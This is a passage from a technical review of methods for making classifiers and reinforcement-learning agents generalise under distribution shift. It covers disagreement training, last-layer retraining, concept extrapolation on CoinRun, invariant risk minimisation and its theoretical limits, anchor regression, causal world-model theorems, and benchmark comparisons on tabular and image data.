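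The last column uses what Teney and colleagues call oracle selection. They measure every model on the test set and report the highest accuracy. As in Benoit and colleagues' experiments, this figure is an upper bound on what any real selection rule could achieve, because the rule must choose from the same models.

Teney and colleagues defend the practice because they want to know whether training produces better models, and they want the answer to apply to any selection method, including future ones. They disagree with the recommendation in DomainBed, a large comparison of training methods, that each method should include its own selection rule. They also argue that comparisons with single-model methods are fair, because researchers rarely publish a method that doesn't improve test-set results, so the published methods have also been selected by test performance. This is a reasonable point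 about fairness between papers, but it does not help a user who has to choose a model.

The oracle matters less on PACS than on the collages of four small images. On PACS, a model picked at random from the penalised set has an expected accuracy of 82.9%, as good as the best of the independent models, so the improvement does not depend entirely on ideal selection. On the collages, a model is typically good on only one of the four test sets, so a user who picks the wrong model may do no better than guessing.

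### Using the labels to retrain or reweight

A developer who has to label some target images anyway could use those labels to correct an ordinary network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary networks often learn the right feature but give it too little weight in the final layer. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains a network in the usual way, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of each combination of label and spurious feature.

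An experiment on Waterbirds tested the argument with a pretrained ResNet-50. When the background matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It rose to 94% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode this information. This fits the finding that D-BAT and DivDis depend heavily on pretraining, since useful bird features were available even to an ordinary classifier.

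DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on the original Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 85.6% and 55.0% for DivDis. But DFR fitted its last layer on a balanced part of the validation set, so the two methods did not use the same amount of labelling.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with DFR and ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, where no training image breaks the correlation. They gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled target images. For ordinary training, these images were all mismatched and were added to the training set. DivDis had a higher worst-group accuracy with 4 labels than either competitor had with 128. It also used labels more efficiently than both when its labelled images were chosen at random.

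The difference is plausible because choosing between two heads requires only one bit of information, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each class. But the label counts exclude the unlabelled target images that DivDis also trained on, in which bird and background did not always match. DFR had an advantage too, because its labelled images were balanced across the combinations of bird and background. The comparison supports disagreement training when unlabelled target images are plentiful and labels are scarce, although it comes from DivDis's developers.

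Last-layer retraining also fails if the network has not kept the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the harder feature from most of their two-part images, even when the simple one matched every label. The exception was when digits were paired with vehicles under a complete correlation, the task on which DivDis reached more than 75%. Networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features from all layers. Last-layer retraining also needs a retraining set free of the spurious correlation, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, and balancing such a set requires knowing which feature is spurious.

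Another use of the labels lies between choosing one head and retraining. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads but give more weight to those that do well on a few target examples. Their method, HyRe, sets the weight of head $k$ to

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-L_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-L_j)},$$

where, for classification, $L_k$ is the number of labelled examples that the head gets wrong. If the animal classifier gets three labelled photographs right and the background classifier gets all three wrong, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. The weighted probability for the cow on sand is then 0.94 instead of 0.5. One wrong label changes the weights but does not decide the outcome alone.

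HyRe has no disagreement penalty and relies on random differences between the heads. In a synthetic test, it did better than fine-tuning when there were few labels, but fine-tuning overtook it when there were more. Reweighting cannot recover a preference that no combination of the heads can express. This matters when the set lacks a good member, as in a test on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Equal weights gave 50.9% accuracy on comparisons about harmlessness, reweighting raised this to 57.7%, and a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%.

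### Asking a person which goal was meant

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have applied the same two steps to goals. For example, recordings of happy people fit both the goal of making people happy and the goal of producing more such recordings. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI developed an approach called concept extrapolation, in which a system forms different interpretations of its goal and can ask a person which one is right.

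In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simple platform game in which an agent learns by trial and error to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already shown that agents trained this way often run past a coin in a new position and continue to the end of the level.

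Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm called ACE. The agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person would then see a typical high-scoring image for each and pick the correct one. With the coin reward selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two rewards, without a person choosing between them.

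The table gives the share of 50,000 new levels in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| Random choice of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, coin reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent's score is only slightly above that of random rightward moves, so it apparently collected most of its coins in passing. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This behaviour is better evidence of a changed goal than the scores alone.

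The prudent agent did better than the standard one because a single route can often reach both the coin and the right-hand end of the level. Averaged rewards would be less useful in a level where the agent could reach only one of them. Averaging two classifiers allows no such compromise, because a photograph of a cow on sand has to get one label or the other.

A weakness of the comparison between the standard and ACE agents is that only the ACE agent trained further on levels of the same kind as the test levels. Some of the 12.6-point difference may therefore come from practice with those levels rather than from a better goal. Giving a standard agent the same extra practice, with rewards for going right, would have separated the two effects. Training another agent on these levels with the true coin reward would have shown how much of the remaining 28% was avoidable.

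ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot check from the paper how it produced exactly two candidates, or how often it would find the right ones in another game. The result depends on the intended goal being one of the two. If the candidates had been "reach the right-hand end" and "touch the right-hand wall", neither answer from the person could have produced an agent that sought the coin. The paper reports that the candidates matched the two readings ACE's developers had in mind, but gives no guarantee that they would.

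The abstract's claim that the agent "uses no new reward information in the new environment" is true of the prudent version, but a person's choice does add information about the reward, though only one bit. The choice was easy to make because two game images could show the difference. In the earlier example, a picture of a happy person would fit both goals, so a useful question would have to show what the system would do under each goal.

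Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half of the 50 examples, and that the company hoped to need none. A developer who already suspects that the coin's position is the problem can solve it more directly by varying the position in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Like retraining on a balanced dataset, this requires knowing beforehand which feature to vary.

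## When theory says causal predictors can be learned

Disagreement training keeps predictors that fit the training labels about as well as possible, but a causal predictor may fit them less well than its rivals. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce their own method with a small linear problem of this kind. Suppose $X_1$ is the dose of a drug, $Y$ is its concentration in a patient's blood, and $X_2$ is the reading of a meter that measures the concentration. The dose causes the concentration, and the concentration causes the reading:

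$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

All quantities are measured from their averages. $X_1$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent and have variance 1 in training. The task is to predict $Y$ from $aX_1 + bX_2$. If $v$ is the variance of the meter's noise $N_2$, the mean squared error is

$$(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2 v.$$

At $v = 1$, least squares gives weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and an error of 0.5. The causal predictor uses only the dose ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and has an error of 1. At another hospital with a worse meter ($v = 9$), the least-squares predictor's error would rise to 2.5, while the causal predictor's would stay at 1.

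### When the causal predictor fits the training data worse

A method that accepts only predictors with the lowest training error excludes the causal predictor here, because its error is twice the minimum. Raising the permitted error to 1 would include the causal predictor, but also many others. One of them, $\tfrac23 X_2$, ignores the dose and has an error of 0.67 in training and 4.22 with the worse meter.

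D-BAT's worst-case bound assumes that the predictor we want is among those that fit the training data best, so it does not cover this case. Teney and colleagues also keep every model's ordinary training loss when they add their gradient penalty. A strong enough penalty could make either method accept a higher training error, but it would not favour a predictor that uses the dose over predictors that differ in other ways. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, because the reading carries information about $N_1$, the part of the concentration that the dose does not explain.

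If we remove the noise from the training data, dose, concentration and reading are always equal, and every predictor with $a + b = 1$ has zero error. The near-optimal set now includes the causal predictor as well as the one that uses only the meter. Waterbirds-CC and the images that pair digits with vehicles resemble this case, so success on them is weak evidence that disagreement training would work when the spurious feature adds information.

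### What one environment leaves open

More data from the same hospital would not reveal which predictor is causal. Consider a different world in which the meter reading somehow determines the concentration, and the concentration determines the dose:

$$Y = \tfrac23 X_2 + M_1, \qquad X_1 = \tfrac12 Y + M_2.$$

If $X_2$ has variance 3, $M_1$ has variance 2/3, $M_2$ has variance 1/2, and all noise is Gaussian, this world produces the same joint distribution of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ as the original one. The causal predictor in this world is $\tfrac23 X_2$. An algorithm given only the training distribution cannot distinguish the two worlds. Teney and colleagues argue that this holds for supervised learning in general, because causal properties are not properties of the joint distribution and so cannot be learned from even infinitely many independent examples drawn from it.

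A doctor would immediately reject the reversed world because they know, from outside the dataset, that a meter reading does not put a drug into anyone's blood. Richens and Everitt (2024) likewise note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that nobody can recover the direction of causation from a joint distribution without further assumptions about how the data arose. The no-free-lunch results show that a learner needs some assumption, and causal theory provides several specific ones.

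### Invariance across environments

The most developed assumption is that the mechanism producing $Y$ stays the same while other parts of the system change. An environment is one of several data sources that share this mechanism but differ in other ways, such as hospitals with different meters. The table shows the best linear predictor for each choice of inputs in two such hospitals.

| Inputs | Weights at $v=1$ | Weights at $v=9$ | Error at $v=1$ | Error at $v=9$ |
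|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| Dose and reading | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used this idea to build a method called invariant causal prediction. It tests every subset $S$ of the inputs and keeps those for which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all environments. It reports the inputs that belong to every subset it kept. In the table, both the dose and the empty set pass, so the method reports no causes. A third hospital with more varied doses would rule out the empty set, because the concentrations there would also vary more.

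This caution protects against false claims but can miss true causes, as Arjovsky and colleagues saw in their simulations. They also list practical obstacles. The number of subsets doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give about a million. The method requires measured variables with a meaningful causal graph, which a photograph's pixels do not have. It also compares the distributions of prediction errors across environments, so it can reject the right subset if the noise in $Y$ differs between them.

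Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' alternative, learns the features instead of choosing among given ones. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ on top of it such that the same $w$ is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

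where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies all predictions by a number $w$ and measures how fast the loss changes at $w = 1$:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The penalty is zero if no environment would gain from slightly larger or smaller predictions. With the two hospitals, $aX_1 + bX_2$ meets this condition when

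$$(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b) - b^2 v = 0$$

for both $v = 1$ and $v = 9$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $8b^2 = 0$, so the predictor cannot use the meter. The remaining equation is $a(1-a) = 0$, which allows only $a = 0$ and $a = 1$. The causal predictor has the lower error of the two, so a strong enough penalty selects it even though it does not fit either hospital best.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images with the same structure. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so no classifier could get more than 75% right from the shape alone. The digit's colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

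| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 scored almost 17 points lower than ordinary training in the training environments and about 50 points higher in the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRMv1's settings were chosen using the test environment, while those for ordinary training were not. When they ran both methods with random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss on this task. But choosing the settings by performance in the training environments would have produced a model worse than one that always predicts zero.

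### When the training environments are too few or too alike

Two hospitals were enough in the linear example because only one spurious feature varied. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear representations. If there are $d$ inputs, the representation has rank $r$ (it keeps $r$ independent combinations of them), and the number of sufficiently different environments exceeds

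$$d - r + \frac{d}{r},$$

then a predictor that is invariant in training is invariant in all environments. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, this means more than 100 environments. They suspected that far fewer are often enough, since two had worked in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper limit for linear classification. Their model has features with a stable link to the label and $d_e$ environmental features, whose link to the label varies between environments. Given unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, the best solution to the IRM problem is the right predictor if and only if $E > d_e$. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss than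 the right predictor.

This can happen with two environmental features. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the features average 1 and 2 times the label in one environment and 2 and 1 times the label in another, with noise of variance 1. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages three times the label in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, and IRM does not rule it out. In an environment where both features' relationships to the label reverse, that classifier is wrong about 98% of the time. A third training environment in which each feature averages exactly the label would rule it out, because the sum would then average only twice the label. Photographs may have thousands of such features, and few datasets come from thousands of distinct sources.

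For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves correctly close to the training environments and like ordinary training everywhere else. It differs from the right predictor on at most a share

$$p_\varepsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\varepsilon - 1, (\varepsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of the training inputs, where $\varepsilon > 1$ sets how wide an area counts as close. With 100 environmental features and $\varepsilon = 2$, that is about four inputs in a million, so the IRMv1 penalty is nearly zero. In a sufficiently distant environment where the spurious correlations reverse, the predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs. Like Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 2, this proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several variants of IRM that other groups had proposed.

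More environments do not always help either. Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, while colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives half the mean squared error, including for a test environment where colour disagrees in 90% of cases.

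| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version, which IRMv1 approaches as its penalty grows, does worse in the test than ordinary training. It requires only that scaling all predictions up or down would not help, whereas the full condition requires a given value of the representation to go with the same average label in every environment. The linear version therefore accepts additional predictors that rely on colour, and one of these has the lowest training loss. Adding any number of environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time leads to the same choice. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did better than the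 theory predicts but lost its advantage over ordinary training, performing about as well.

They also examine when an invariance found in training extends to unseen environments. Suppose one or more parameters, such as the reliability of the colour, describe each environment. Suppose also that the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of these parameters, meaning that a power series can describe it around each point. With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two environments are then enough to identify everything that is invariant under the full condition. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the parameters, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change just outside the range they cover.

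Finite samples add another difficulty because measured frequencies never match the true ones exactly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which linear IRM finds the right predictor and changed the frequencies by at most half a percentage point. Only the predictor that always outputs zero still met the strict condition. A moderate penalty avoids this, but there is no established way to choose its size without data from the shifted distribution.

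### Sparse changes and simple descriptions

Another proposal uses the causal structure of the whole system. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2021 that a causal system consists of independent mechanisms, and that a natural change usually affects only a few of them. In the drug example, the mechanisms are the factors of

$$P(X_1)\,P(Y \mid X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid Y).$$

We can also factorise the same distribution in other orders, but more factors may then change between environments. The table shows how many change in two example cases.

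| Factorisation | Meter becomes noisier | Doses become more varied |
|---|---|---|
| $P(X_1)\,P(Y \mid X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid Y)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $P(Y)\,P(X_1 \mid Y)\,P(X_2 \mid Y)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $P(X_2)\,P(Y \mid X_2)\,P(X_1 \mid Y)$ | 2 | 3 |

A learner that prefers the fewest changes would reject the order that starts with the meter after seeing either change. It would need to see the doses change to tell whether the dose causes the concentration or the reverse. Counting changes gives information that the invariance of a single predictor does not, but it depends on few factors changing. A new hospital may have different patients, doses and meters, in which case every factor changes in every order and counting changes does not help to choose between the orders.

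Mechanisms can also depend on one another when people respond to them. If doctors give smaller doses because they know their meter is unreliable, a change to the meter changes the doses too. Richens and Everitt note that assuming independent mechanisms is equivalent to assuming that the data-generating process contains no agents. That is a strong assumption for medical records, or for photographs whose subjects and settings people chose.

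A learner that prefers simple causal descriptions does not need data from a second environment. This works when describing each mechanism separately takes less space in the true causal order than in any other. That condition fails in the drug example because the reversed Gaussian world also consists of straight-line relationships with independent noise and takes just as many numbers to describe. If the noise were uniform, the reversed relationships would no longer have independent noise and would take more space to describe. The learner can therefore use simplicity to find the causal direction in some systems, but only if it already has a suitable way to measure simplicity, and no program can compute the shortest possible description in general.

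A short description of the process also doesn't imply that the causal predictor is simple. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ is a million times a combination of its causes, and the effects of $Y$ are at least a million times larger than $Y$. Predicting $Y$ from its causes takes very large weights, while predicting it from its effects takes tiny ones. When there are more inputs than training examples, many solutions fit perfectly, and a training method that favours small weights leads to a predictor that uses the effects. The simplicity bias of neural networks applies to the predictor, so it can favour a non-causal predictor even when the causal account of the data is the simplest one.

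### Unlimited and limited shifts

Causal predictors have their clearest theoretical advantage when the shift can be arbitrarily large. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all environments that leave the average of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged and keep the noise in $Y$ within a finite range, while the other variables may change in any way. Across these environments, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error uses only the direct causes of $Y$. If a predictor also gives a meter reading a weight of just 0.001, and the meter breaks and always shows a million, the prediction shifts by 1,000 and the squared error grows by about a million.

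Real meters are rarely that bad. Suppose the variance of the meter's noise can be anything up to $V$. The best worst-case predictor then has

$$b = \frac{1}{1+V}, \qquad a = 1 - b, \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \frac{V}{1+V}.$$

For $V = 9$, the reading gets a weight of 0.1 and the worst-case error is 0.9, slightly lower than the causal predictor's 1. The next table compares three predictors.

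| Weight on the reading | Error at $v=1$ | Error at $v=9$ | Error at $v=99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (least squares) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.00 |
| 0.1 (compromise) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0 (causal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compromise does better than the causal predictor in both hospitals considered so far, but does worse if the noise grows far beyond the expected range. As $V$ increases, the best weight on the reading approaches zero but never reaches it while $V$ is finite.

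Anchor regression, a method for linear models by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, makes this compromise adjustable. It uses an anchor $A$, an observed variable that affects the system from outside, such as the hospital a patient attends. If $r$ is the prediction error, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big],$$

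where linear regression on the anchor supplies $\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]$. The second term is the part of the error that the anchor predicts. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula reduces to ordinary least squares.

Suppose the original meters also read one unit too high in half of the hospitals and one unit too low in the rest. With $a = 1 - b$, the objective is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2,$$

and its minimum is at $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$. Ordinary least squares gives the reading a weight of 1/3, $\gamma = 8$ gives it 0.1, and the weight approaches zero as $\gamma$ grows. The objective is also exactly the mean squared error when the meters are off by $\sqrt\gamma$ units instead of one. Choosing $\gamma = 8$ therefore minimises the worst-case error for meters that are off by up to about 2.8 units.

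The user has to estimate how much larger future shifts will be than those in training. The method also protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. If all the training hospitals had used identical meters, the last term would have been zero and no value of $\gamma$ would have reduced the weight on the reading.

An invariant predictor may not have the lowest worst-case loss, even when the training environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two predictors are both invariant. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the other has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, the second predictor has the lower training loss and IRM selects it, but its loss can approach 0.50 in other environments.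 This difference is small, but it can't be detected from the training data.

### Whether robust agents need a causal model

These results use causal assumptions to derive predictors that cope with a shift. Richens and Everitt prove a converse, that an agent that copes well with enough shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. Here an agent is anything that makes a decision to maximise a known utility, so a classifier that chooses a label is an agent. Its regret in an environment is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy there, given the same observations.

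The theorem covers local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. It also covers mixtures of these interventions, in which each happens with some probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, and that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment.

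Suppose an agent has a policy with zero regret for every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. Then, except in finely tuned cases, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is at most $\delta$, the policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ for small $\delta$, though weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

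The proof extracts the model by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether a patient is infected, and sees nothing about the patient. An experimenter first cures the patient with a known probability $q$. If the original probability of infection is $P$, an optimal agent switches its guess from "infected" to "healthy" when

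$$(1-q)P = \tfrac12.$$

A switch at $q = 0.375$ shows that $P = 0.8$. Repeating the procedure with some patients deliberately exposed to the virus and others kept unexposed would show how exposure affects infection. An agent that may lose up to 0.05 points on average could switch too early or too late, so the estimate of $P$ would lie between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt also tested their procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden binary variables.

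Low regret under every shift is a different goal from low worst-case error. In the drug example, the causal predictor has a regret of 0.5 with the original meter and 0.1 with the worse one, because a predictor suited to each meter would do better. An agent that knows $v$ has zero regret only if it gives the reading a weight of $1/(1+v)$, which depends on how the concentration affects the reading. A fixed predictor that uses only the dose contains no information about that effect. Disagreement training returns fixed predictors, so the theorem does not imply that a predictor that stays accurate under a particular shift must contain a causal model.

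The theorem also requires robustness to a much wider set of shifts than the new backgrounds an animal classifier might cope with. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove this. They also say that selection bias is not naturally an intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link between cows and pastures to selection bias, so this standard example fits the theorem imperfectly.

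The result implies that an algorithm could guarantee low regret for all these shifts only if its training data identified the causal model, which labelled data from one environment generally cannot do. Unlabelled data from the new environments can help. An intervention on the label changes the distribution of the features if the label causes them, but not if they cause the label. A learner that knows the intervention was on the label could therefore tell the direction of causation from unlabelled inputs. In disagreement training, the learner gets unlabelled images without this information.

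Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. According to its title, one paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) obtains the result "even under mediation", meaning for agents whose decisions do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that pursue goals over many steps. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) describes that paper's result as recovering a model of how actions change the environment from the policy of a highly competent agent that fully observes the environment.

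Nayebi objects that these theorems require competence in the worst case and policies without randomness, and proves a version for average regret and random policies. In his setup, the agent bets on whether an action will lead to a particular state at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts or more often. If it switches bets at around $k = 30$ out of 100, it acts as though the probability were about 0.3. For one choice of the constants in his bound, the average error of the probabilities recovered in this way is at most

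$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n} + 1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term of order $1/n$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret as a share of the best achievable success rate. With 10,000 attempts and a regret of 2%, the main terms add up to about 0.047. With a single attempt the bound is useless, and Nayebi notes that short-sighted goals do not require an accurate model.

Nayebi also recovers less than a full causal model. The recovered model predicts what follows an action, provided that choosing the action counts as an intervention, but it does not generally identify causal links between parts of the same state, such as an animal and its background. It also cannot determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. When the agent sees only part of the environment, different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so Nayebi proves only that the agent's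 memory must distinguish histories that call for different bets. He adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a difference that its goals never test.

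## Comparisons across many models and datasets

A causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error when a shift can be arbitrarily large, but a predictor that also uses other features can do better when the shift is mild. These theoretical results don't show which kind of shift is common in practice, so several research groups have trained or collected many models and compared their accuracy on existing datasets.

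### Causal features in tabular data

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is a table of interpretable features, divided into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on some domains and tested them on others.

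They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counts as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes features whose effect is uncertain or runs in both directions. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal, including education and former smoking. The wider set has 17, including obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure, are anti-causal, meaning diabetes affects them.

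In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, allowing for statistical error. The wider causal set did better than the narrow one in every task. The narrow set often contained too little information to be useful, and in seven tasks its models essentially predicted the most common label for everyone. For predicting hospital deaths, it had only five of the 7,491 features, while the wider set had 1,445. The wider set is therefore a fairer test of causal features, but it did not beat the full set either.

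Nastl and Hardt found little sign that causal predictors lose less accuracy in a new domain, even if they start from a lower level. In seven tasks, the loss was significantly smaller with all features than with the narrow causal set. The causal set had the significantly smaller loss only when predicting hospital deaths, where the causal models predicted the majority label. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features.

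Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and four related causal training methods. In all eight, none of these methods did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned at least one cause in only one of them.

Sorting features by hand can lead to mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The conclusion changed in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Some models for that task did better in new domains without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the result, so this exception does not favour causal predictors.

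Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the supposedly causal features were often the unstable ones. They examined three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features in the causal sets, including place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relationship with the label, while the relationship hardly changed for many non-causal features. They infer that either the features were sorted wrongly or unmeasured variables affected the label. In theory, stability is guaranteed only for the complete causal mechanism, and a dataset rarely records every cause.

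They also simulated a case in which the causal predictor wins. In a simplified version with one stable feature $x$ and one unstable feature $r$, the label is

$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $s = 1$ in training and may change in the test. If $x$, $r$ and the noise are independent and have variance 1, a predictor trained on both features has a test error of $1 + (1-s)^2$, while a predictor trained on $x$ alone has an error of $1 + s^2$. At $s = 1$ the errors are 1 and 2, and at $s = -1$ they are 5 and 2. Using $r$ therefore pays until its link with the label falls below half its training strength. Machlanski and colleagues call $r$ non-causal, but it appears in the equation that produces $y$. The simulation thus supports using stable features, whether or not they are causal.

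This reply is more an explanation of Nastl and Hardt's result than a refutation of it. A developer who knew in advance which features would remain stable could use them, but could not identify them from one domain's data alone. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but argue that its assumptions rarely hold in such datasets. They point out that social scientists expect causal effects to vary between places. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

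They also suggest a reason the full feature set does so well. If two domains differ only in how often each input occurs, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the other. Standard methods often come close to that classifier on tabular data with few features, so leaving out any informative feature can only reduce accuracy.

### Methods designed for new domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed test suite. It similarly compared ERM with IRM and other training methods, using seven image datasets, each with several domains. According to Nastl and Hardt, no method systematically outperformed ERM. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes most existing methods as no better than simple baselines on recent benchmarks.

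Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz paid particular attention to how researchers choose a method's settings. If researchers use test labels, which a user would not have, a method with many settings gets many chances to score well. In DomainBed, they therefore consider a method incomplete without a selection rule. One common rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. This is fair to methods that aim for high training accuracy, but it works against methods that give up some of it. On the coloured digits, for instance, it would choose ordinary training over IRMv1, although IRMv1 did far better in the test.

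The choice of datasets matters as much as the selection rule. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) observes that only the coloured digits in DomainBed have an explicit spurious correlation. The other datasets mainly test whether a classifier generalises to a new style or location. DomainBed's result is therefore good evidence against a general benefit from these methods, but weaker evidence about whether they can stop a classifier from relying on a strong shortcut.

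*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) comes closer to testing that by adding artificial shifts to medical data. Special methods beat ERM significantly only when the added spurious correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance when it reversed. The special methods still performed far worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

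### Accuracy and agreement on the line

If special methods seldom help, a developer might simply try to improve ordinary accuracy. In many comparisons, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy after a shift. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. The points form a nearly straight line after a transformation,

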